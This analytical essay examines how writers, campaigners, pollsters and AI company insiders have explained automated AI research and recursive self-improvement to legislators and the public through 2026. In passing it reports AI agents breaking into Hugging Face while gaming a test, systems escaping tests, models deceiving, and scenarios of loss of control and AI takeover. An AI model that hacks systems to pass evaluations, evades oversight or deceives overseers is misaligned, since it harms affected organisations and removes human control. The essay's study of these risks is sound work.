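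Trump has also been dismissive of the warnings. Days before the UN meeting, he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post reports. On the day of the accord, he ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", because he thought "super" described the technology better. The order gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. Specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people at everything, and many of them fear that automated research will lead to it. If officials use the term for all AI, they will need another one for what specialists mean.

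Senator Bernie Sanders used "artificial superintelligence" in its older sense when he proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban its development. Trump rejected the idea because he thinks America should lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Such a ban concerns the result that specialists fear, whereas automated research is one way of reaching it. A company could automate most of its research while people still argued about whether its models were superintelligent.

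Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. Fist and colleagues cite it as an example of a harmful overreaction because it would hold back useful applications of AI along with risky research. They expect more proposals like it if the risks begin to materialise and governments have prepared nothing better.

Jobs are a major theme for governments as well as the public. The Jakarta Post listed AI's threat to jobs, along with cybersecurity, as a major part of the agenda when leaders met at the UN. But a government would learn little about automated AI research from employment figures. Frontier companies employ so few researchers that replacing all of them would barely change the national figures, and the companies might give them other work.

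The White House accord treats AI more like a product. The four layers are meant to reassure companies, customers and the public that it "is operating as intended". This works well for many dangers, because an auditor can check whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. It works less well for automated AI research, because a coding agent that makes its successor twice as capable is operating as intended.

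The 22 leaders described the risk as one of losing control, the framing that best fits the specialists' fear. But their examples, AI systems that had escaped tests and broken into real systems, don't explain why control might get harder once models help build their successors.

Campaigners sometimes tailor their description of the risk to their audience. When the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan in March 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked for a moratorium on systems that could escape human control, including those able to improve themselves. It presented this as a way to protect the presidency from losing power to AI. That may have been a shrewd way to interest a president, but it makes the danger sound like a threat only to the presidency.

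### What do legislators know about it?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of legislators or their staff on automated AI research, so the best available evidence is indirect. The wording of the AI Incident Reporting Act suggests that at least a few congressional offices understand the argument, and one researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that many politicians were better informed than academics.

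We can't infer much about the typical legislator from either. A few staff members can write a bill, possibly with help from outside experts, and legislators can support it for reasons unrelated to RSI. Leaving the subject out of a document also doesn't prove ignorance. The 22 leaders may have known the argument well but preferred wording that as many governments as possible would sign.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by surveying staff who worked on a bill and staff who didn't. They could ask both groups to describe in their own words how AI might speed up AI development, and to say whether existing laws cover a model that a company never releases. Comparing the answers would show whether the knowledge has spread beyond the people who needed it.

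### Would a ban outlaw ordinary research?

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball worries that fear of recursive self-improvement (RSI) will lead to laws against using AI to improve AI, which researchers have long done. Taken literally, such a law would stop an engineer from asking a coding agent to fix the program that feeds data to a model in training, or a company from using a language model to filter out bad training data. Both are examples of what he calls weak recursion.

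Ball compares the people who fear RSI to the climate movement. In his view, that movement began by opposing carbon emissions and came to oppose growth and energy use in general. He thinks the dangers of better AI usually come with benefits. For instance, the holes an AI system finds in software were already there, and a hostile government may already know about them.

He supports regulation that would require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators, undergo audits and disclose worrying incidents even when nobody got hurt. He also wants the law to keep people in control "not just in name but in actual fact", which puts him closer to the IDAIS-Beijing scientists than his opposition to a ban might suggest.

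People who want limits can reply that a limit doesn't have to be a ban. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power used to make models more capable, and to make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. If the wait were two months, the engineer could still fix her program with the previous model, and outsiders would have two months to examine the new one before the company used it to help build its successor.

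A delay would also make safety researchers wait for the new model, which might be better at spotting misbehaviour in other AI systems. Lawmakers could exempt them, but Ball points out that some safety research, such as work on how models function internally, can also make models more capable. A company could therefore describe much of its ordinary research as safety work to qualify.

Fist and colleagues would restrict only the riskiest kinds of research, above thresholds based on careful analysis, rather than impose a general ban. But enforcing a threshold requires a way to measure when a company crosses it. In a critique of one proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that metrics for recursive self-improvement and loss of control "do not yet exist", and that developing what the framework needs would take years. A fixed delay is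 cruder than a threshold, but a regulator could enforce it without having to measure recursive self-improvement.

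## How have writers, campaigners and researchers tried to explain it?

Journalists and governments have mostly left the research loop unexplained, but writers, campaigners and researchers have tried to explain it. Since 2025 they have published a month-by-month scenario, a book, long essays and expensive videos. They have also run crisis games and briefed legislators.

People who say that such an effort "worked" may mean that it achieved reach, understanding, agreement or action. A video about AI that builds AI has reach if ten million people click on it. Some viewers may understand it well enough to tell a friend how one model helps to make the next. Some may agree with the makers that this is dangerous, and a few may act, for example by writing to a representative or changing jobs. Viewers can also understand the process but expect it to stall, or sign a petition without having followed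 the argument. Nearly all the published figures measure reach or agreement.

### An invented company

The best-known explanation, "AI 2027", is a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its models to speed up research on the next.

*AI 2027* explains the risk through a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, the company's AI agents help it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than people could alone. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than anyone, but progress is only about four times as fast because extra coding no longer helps much. By the autumn a newer model also does the research, and OpenBrain makes about a year's progress each week. The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and AI wipes out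 humanity, and another in which it slows down and people survive.

In "AI 2027", 200,000 AI programmers bring only a fourfold speed-up, and a reader who wonders why has already met the idea behind Amdahl's law. But a story can show only one outcome for each uncertainty, and in this one the next improvement always comes in time. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses "AI 2027" as an example of a faster takeoff and an economic model from Epoch AI as an example of a slower one, in which change takes 5 to 20 years and comes mainly from chips and robots. People who read only the story might not know about the slower scenario.

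Vivid stories can also mislead people about which risks matter most. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027". He may matter more than a million other readers to people who want to influence policy, but we can't tell from his remark whether the part about AI automating its own research was what he remembered.

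AI 2027 attaches dates to its predictions, so readers can check them. In early 2026 the forecasters publicly checked their own predictions, which few forecasters do, and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the predicted speed. At that rate, the automated coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. Because the title contains a year, many people will treat a delay as a refutation, although the loop could work just as described and take longer.

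Crisis exercises let people act out a scenario instead of reading about it. Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 of them before writing the scenario. The research institute RAND has run exercises in which participants play the US president's most senior security advisers during an emergency involving advanced AI. Having to make a decision before the next round may teach players how little time a fast loop of AI improving AI would leave, which is hard to feel when reading a report. But the organisers choose how fast the AI improves. If every round brings a more capable model, players experience an intelligence explosion without seeing any evidence for one. Organisers don't seem to have published tests of what players understood before and after.

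### Two cents a view

80,000 Hours turned "AI 2027" into a video for its YouTube channel AI in Context. The channel's makers wrote in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that they wanted to "inform, entertain, and energize". They had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by the end of 2025 and has since passed 10 million.

The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or just under two cents a view. A second video, about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views in a shorter time, at about six cents a view. The average view of the first video lasted a little under ten minutes, or 29 percent of its length, so many of the viewers counted can't have seen the ending.

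The team doesn't have good data on who watches or whether the videos change what anyone does. It thinks an hour of watching could reasonably be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Because that range spans a factor of 100, a precise cost per hour is little help in judging cost-effectiveness.

In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety video channels. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching by three scores: how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys an important message, and how closely that message matches the evaluator's values. Then they divided the result by the cost. Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.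 For comparison, paying people the world's average hourly income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch set the second score by watching the videos and talking to people, not by testing viewers, so it doesn't directly measure understanding. The third score partly reflects whether the scorer agrees with the video. One creator complained that the evaluators had underestimated his audience and overestimated his costs, and calculated that his short videos should have received 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. Abramovitch conceded that there were probably some mistakes in the data but stood by his figure for the costs. The response *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

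Some critics of 80,000 Hours' first video said it told a story without making an argument. In *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), 80,000 Hours admits that its first two videos had circled the main idea "without hitting it head-on". The third is about the argument that the current path to superintelligence will kill everyone.

### Relativity or Lego?

Anthropic's Jack Clark published *Automating AI Research* in issue 455 of his newsletter, Import AI. He goes through the jobs that make up AI research and describes how well AI does each one, rather than telling a story.

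One of these jobs is repeating other people's experiments. In September 2024, the best system scored about 21.5 percent on the hardest tasks in a test of whether AI can reproduce a research paper's results from its code. Fifteen months later, another system scored 95.5 percent. Another job is further training a small, half-finished language model. By April 2026, the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 percent on a test of this, compared with 51 percent for versions made by human researchers. Readers who have never seen a training run can follow these comparisons and see where AI still falls short.

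Clark then says he thinks AI research is more like building with Lego than like discovering general relativity. Researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. If he is right, AI doesn't need radical new ideas to automate most of its own development. He concedes that it can't yet come up with such ideas, but he sees very early signs that it may be able to advance science. In one of his examples, mathematicians used a Google system on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting.

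Clark "reluctantly" estimates a chance of about 60 percent that a frontier model will be able to train its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. If that hasn't happened by then, he says, the current approach to AI probably has some fundamental deficiency. Critics often complain that forecasts about recursive self-improvement can't be proved wrong, but Clark at least gives a date and says what it would mean if his forecast failed.

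He also warns readers that every benchmark has flaws, and asks them to look at the overall trend. This works if the flaws are unrelated, because then they roughly cancel out. But most of his tests have answers that a computer can check, and adding more tests of that kind doesn't remove this shared weakness. One of his main examples is the coding test SWE-bench. OpenAI had already declared in February 2026 that the test's widely used "Verified" version no longer measured coding ability well, partly because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data.

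Clark explains the danger most clearly with a calculation. If a method makes an AI system behave as intended with 99.9 percent accuracy, and each generation passes on its errors to the next, accuracy falls to about 95 percent after 50 generations (0.999⁵⁰) and about 61 percent after 500. This shows why a repeated process needs a higher standard than a single one, but it assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. The decline also takes many generations. With a new one every month, 50 would take more than four years, so the calculation is alarming mainly to people who already expect the loop to run fast.

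Clark wrote for people willing to read several thousand words about benchmarks. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer reached a far larger audience in February 2026 with "Something Big Is Happening", which got tens of millions of views on X. He compared the moment to a time his readers remember, February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and most were going about lives that would soon be disrupted.

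Shumer's comparison with February 2020 conveys speed and the experience of being caught unprepared, but it doesn't convey the loop in which AI helps build better AI, because a virus doesn't design its successor. Shumer made that point separately, noting that OpenAI had used early versions of a coding model to help build the finished one. The comparison also assumes what sceptics dispute, because readers know what followed February 2020, and accepting the analogy means accepting the forecast. Shumer runs an AI company, and his advice to pay for the best models may be sound, but it also benefits the industry.

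### Graphs, assistants and "automating automation"

The 80,000 Hours article on feedback loops opens with a graph of the world economy over two thousand years. The line is almost flat until about 1800 and then rises steeply. At the right-hand end, a speech bubble reads "My life is normal, and nothing weird ever happens". The joke makes the reasonable point that people take the growth they grew up with for granted. But a graph of economic history is not evidence about whether AI can speed up its own development.

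The article explains the loop itself by comparing it with office work. If AI could do the job of a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could give each human researcher the equivalent of 100 assistants. Suppose a company starts with 10 million digital workers, and the loop fits three years of progress into one. Better algorithms have recently let the same chips run about three times as many copies each year, so after that year the company would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as many workers, or 270 million. Readers can check every step, including the assumption that three years of progress will fit into one.

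According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies want computers to do the "thinky thing" that lets people build rockets and discover new science. He said the committee's members could think of this as "automating automation".

Legislators have dealt with automation before, so the phrase builds on a familiar idea. It also suggests that this time machines would take over the work of building machines. But Bourgon applied it to all mental work, not just AI research, and said at the same time that such work would become "economically redundant", so a committee member could easily have come away thinking about jobs.

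Campaigners have also gone to legislators one by one. ControlAI, a British group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, wrote in 2025 that very few of the more than 70 lawmakers it had briefed were up to date on AI and its risks. By December of that year, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is one of the few cases where campaigners counted actions and not just viewers, although signing a statement takes little effort. The count doesn't show how many signatories could explain why automated research might make AI harder to control. ControlAI is also reporting on its own success, and legislators who agreed to meet it were probably more open to persuasion than those who didn't.

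| Effort | How it presents the loop | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027" | As a story | Whether its predictions came true |
| AI in Context's first video | As a filmed version of that story | Reach |
| Clark's newsletter | As a list of research jobs, with test scores | No published measure |
| Shumer's essay | As a sequel to February 2020 | Reach |
| 80,000 Hours' article | As a graph and a growing staff of assistants | No published measure |
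| Bourgon's testimony | As "automating automation" | No published measure |
| ControlAI's briefings | In conversation | Action, by counting supporters |

### A book talk at Harvard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The claim in its title is about what happens after the research loop, once somebody has built superintelligence, so people can accept or reject it without any view on how AI research will get there.

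Soares, president of MIRI, spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who chaired the event, put counterarguments to him for much of the 35-minute conversation that followed. The organisers surveyed the audience before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped to assess his own talk.

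About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, though most people (54) gave the same answer both times. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer afterwards and 6 gave a lower one.

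People who had heard little about the subject before changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counterarguments more interesting, but two people are far too few to show that.

Kestin and Soares write that the newcomers' results are 512 times as likely under the best-fitting explanation as under pure chance. Getting nine heads in nine coin tosses would give the same ratio (2⁹ = 512). This is decent evidence that something other than chance moved the newcomers' answers upwards. The talk may have persuaded them, or they may have guessed which answer was expected. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked them again a month later.

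The audience also differed greatly from the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. That left little room for an increase, and the figure rose to 96 percent after his talk. The audience survey measured agreement and confidence, both of which rose, but did not test whether people could explain the argument they had just heard.

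### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics of these campaigns say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these were.

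The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The results on immediate harms were less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

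Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction seems fair. In every group of the third experiment, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But they answered after reading a handful of headlines, and the critics are at least as worried about long-term effects on research grants and parliamentary time, which a survey of individuals can't measure.

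### How much depends on the question?

Campaigners often cite polls to show that the public already agrees with them. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The survey, published as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows how much people's answers depend on the alternatives they are offered.

In a choice between a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's and no regulation at all, 63 percent of voters chose the ban, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety standards. Similarly, 57 percent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no special rules for AI, compared with 38 percent if the alternative came with safeguards. Supporters and opponents of a ban on more powerful AI could therefore both quote the same voters accurately.

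The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, found support ranging from 59 to 78 percent, and presented this as proof that support survives changes in wording. But the eight questions were about different things, from safety reviews to national-security testing, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. The reported sample size is the same for all eight, which suggests that everyone answered every version. A proper experiment would give each version to a different random group, so that one question couldn't influence the answer to the next.

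The highest figures came from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Few people seem likely to object to that, and the question mentioned no drawbacks. The published results include no question about AI that does AI research.

### The trouble with filling people in

Many people who explain science assume that the public disagrees with experts because it knows too little, and that more information will change its mind. Researchers who study science communication call this assumption the deficit model, usually to criticize it.

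One of its best-known critics, the sociologist Brian Wynne, studied sheep farmers in the north of England after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Radioactive rain had fallen on their hills, and government scientists told them that restrictions on selling sheep would last only a few weeks. The restrictions lasted for years. The scientists had based their prediction on a different kind of soil. The farmers knew their own land and came to distrust the scientists, so more leaflets about radiation would not have helped.

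Others found that knowledge can drive people further apart. In 2012 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues published a survey of 1,540 US adults about climate change. Those who knew the most science and were best with numbers were the most divided, rather than the most worried, and each side was closer to the typical view of people who shared its values. Still, the deficit model isn't entirely wrong. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science tended to view it a little more favourably.

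Both criticisms apply to AI. Much of the information about automated research comes from companies that profit from it or groups that want to restrict it, so people can understand the explanation and still distrust its source. So far, AI risk divides Americans by party much less than climate change does. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats and Republicans were five points apart on the off-switch question. If one party adopted the issue, better explanations might start to widen that gap.

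The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland comes closest to testing the effect of balanced information. As it explains in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, it gives people a short briefing on a policy, has them rate arguments for and against it, and then asks what their representatives should do. Experts on each side review the material. The programme doesn't advocate policies, but its partner, Voice of the People, exists to give the public more influence over government and benefits when briefed citizens look sensible and united.

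The programme briefed 3,610 registered voters for *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and 1,202 adults for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. In February 2026 it asked another 2,509 adults about similar proposals for *Common Ground 2026*, apparently without the full briefings and arguments. According to *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), it had chosen these proposals because briefed respondents from both parties had supported them.

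| Share in favour | 2024, briefed | 2025, briefed | 2026, apparently not fully briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes important decisions about people before its use | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Label deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Agree a treaty against fully autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |

The briefed groups weren't noticeably more supportive of the proposals than the others, which is evidence against the idea that information produces agreement. The comparison is rough, because the surveys took place in different years and the first included only registered voters. A survey that briefed a randomly chosen half of its sample would settle the question. Judging by these figures, most people would have supported the proposals without a briefing, and hearing the case against them didn't put many off.

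That isn't because they found the objections weak. In 2025, 83 percent called the first argument for testing AI in advance convincing, and 60 percent called the first argument against it convincing, so at least 43 percent found both convincing. They may have weighed one against the other or simply agreed with each because it sounded reasonable, and the ratings don't show which.

The 2025 briefing mentioned that some experts fear highly intelligent, autonomous AI that people can't control, and that other experts call this exaggerated, but it didn't explain how AI might become so capable. In the 2024 survey, 77 percent supported an international agency to regulate large-scale AI, and in the 2026 survey the same share supported a treaty to regulate it. People can support such regulation without having heard that AI might help to build its successor.

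## What changed when people inside the companies began to warn in public?

Until 2026, it was mostly outsiders and former employees who explained automated AI research to the public, along with a few insiders such as Jack Clark. That summer, large numbers of people who worked at the companies began to warn about it, most of them under their own names. They had seen work that everyone else has to take on trust, but their employers also had a lot to gain or lose from what people believed about AI.

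### A report and a letter

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. Besides its figures on code, the paper described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic considered unlikely. In the second, where Anthropic thought things were probably heading, AI does most of the development while people still set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

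The third future requires research judgement, and Anthropic had some early evidence on whether AI models have it. Its staff picked 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher was about to make a bad choice. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, 64 percent, a gain of about 17 decisions. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

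Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to stop. It expected to slow down or pause itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and argued that one company pausing alone would mainly change who was in front. Scientific American was about right in reporting that companies "should be ready to slow down". In Fortune's headline for Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), the company "urges a global pause on development", with no mention of the conditions.

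In late July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about automated AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating it, that nobody can say exactly how much this will speed up progress, and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this research, but didn't ask it to slow anything down yet.

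akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, of whom 267 were anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which adds that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

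The signatories disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted everyone to slow down, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, attributed the wide support to careful wording, which let people sign without believing that the time to intervene had come or endorsing any particular view of the danger. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many insiders want it to be possible to slow AI development, but much weaker evidence that they want to slow it now.

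Not every report kept this distinction. A CNN article, which the local television station ABC11 ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. Gao had urged this himself, but it was not in the text he signed.

### September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, after four months there, and accused frontier AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his warning drew 142 million views on X alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and stayed at the company, agreed that AI could kill humanity. Even Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

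Axios and Reuters didn't connect Coxon's warning to automated research, and the politicians' first ideas had little to do with it either. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, which could stop a misbehaving system but would do little if a research programme went as the company hoped and moved too fast for anyone to follow.

A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive put automated research first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR's later study of Anthropic gave his claim some support, though its estimate of how much AI had contributed to the speed-up was very uncertain.

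Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This danger is different from the first, though faster research would bring such a swarm sooner. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, not to build a better AI.

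Amodei also explained why he now wanted to slow down, when he had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought that an extra year or two of studying them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

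Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan to slow the AI industry had three steps, beginning with embedded evaluators and ending with international coordination. Sam Altman agreed and said that pacing had been a major topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse of the new models but would not slow the use of AI to automate AI research.

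Also in September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark published a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous researchers in the field. Neither Hinton nor Bengio works for a frontier AI company, so it is harder to accuse them, as insiders are accused, of promoting their own products.

### Fourteen days

On 30 November, less than a month after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI. Three concern risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and one concerns the pace of AI in general. The other is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human intervention or understanding.

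Anthropic adopted a small version of the speed limit itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, confirms the rule and notes that Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He wanted Congress to require the longer wait of every frontier company and to let a qualified agency extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rule exempts safety research and that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

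How much would such a wait slow things down? The researchers can carry on with the previous model in the meantime, so the cost depends on how much better the new one is:

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Progress lost in a 14-day wait | Progress lost in a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.8 days | 15 days |
| 100 percent | 14 days | 75 days |

The losses are in days of work at the old speed. The loss from waiting is small while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and large once the loop speeds up. That is sensible for a speed limit, and it makes the comparison with a control rod fair. But in the first row, the loss under Anthropic's own rule is less than three days per model.

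The mathematician Olle Häggström was close to speechless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that there are six more generations of Claude before nobody can stop the process. Six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days, if no progress happened during the waits. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei advising the driver to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and he now thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

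The wait is also supposed to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Two weeks is short for that, and Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work.

At the same time, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company used the time to improve security and move more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

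Other companies were also talking about AI that improves itself. Ta Nea reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that Google DeepMind was using recursive self-improvement techniques to shape its latest models. In late November, Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI division, warned that AI could in the future automate research and improve itself, and that it could speed up other sciences beyond what people can understand or oversee.

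### What the September polls recorded

Pollsters soon asked about the warnings. The Blaze reports that the consultancy Public First began a survey for Politico the day after Amodei's first essay. Within a week, CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and The Straits Times published *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which carried a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | US adults | On slowing down |
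|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | 48% would pause AI development to reduce risks, 31% would continue unabated |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | Most would slow down, very few would stop completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | 55% said slowing down would be good, 13% bad |

The two polls' results are more consistent than they seem. The only options in the published Politico figures are a pause or full speed, so anyone who wanted something in between had to choose one of them or say they didn't know. CBS's respondents could ask for slower development. Most of them also thought the US must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to combine with a slowdown unless China slowed down too.

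In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk of this, and 26 percent saw a moderate risk. Supporters of both parties were equally likely to think it almost certain, but 58 percent on the left favoured a pause, compared with 44 percent on the right.

Only the Reuters/Ipsos report compares its result with one from before September. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. The later poll has a margin of error of about 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4 points (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2), so the true share may not have changed at all. In the later poll, 11 percent thought the effect was positive, and half were unsure or didn't answer.

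That is a small change, given that one person's warning had just been viewed 142 million times. But earlier polls show that many Americans were already worried. The warnings may have given people who were already uneasy a reason to pay attention, without making many others uneasy.

These polls couldn't show that the warnings had moved opinion, even if it had moved a lot, because other events could have moved it too. The letter came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* notes. Anthropic had reported break-ins of its own. The midterm elections were on 3 November, and anger about data centres was putting pressure on candidates. Amodei's essay used the Hugging Face attack as one of its two arguments, so a reader who changed her mind after reading it might have been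 persuaded by the attack.

To separate the causes, pollsters would have needed an experiment in which some people read the employees' letter, others read about the break-in and a third group read neither. Failing that, they could have questioned the same people every week from June onwards. The Politico, CBS and Reuters/Ipsos polls did neither.

Some evidence suggests that concern lasted into October, when most people in the Associated Press and NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. But that poll used a different question, so its results can't be compared with the September figures to show a trend. The Reuters/Ipsos question is better for tracking change because the pollsters have asked it repeatedly since March. Asking it again in a quiet month after the elections would show whether September was a peak.

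### Did people learn the mechanism or only the alarm?

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Many of them had presumably come across the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or at least a sentence about AI that builds AI. But they could have followed the news without learning what the companies wanted to slow down, and none of the published questions from September covered this.

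CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Someone who already fears for her job may easily treat a warning about AI as part of the same worry.

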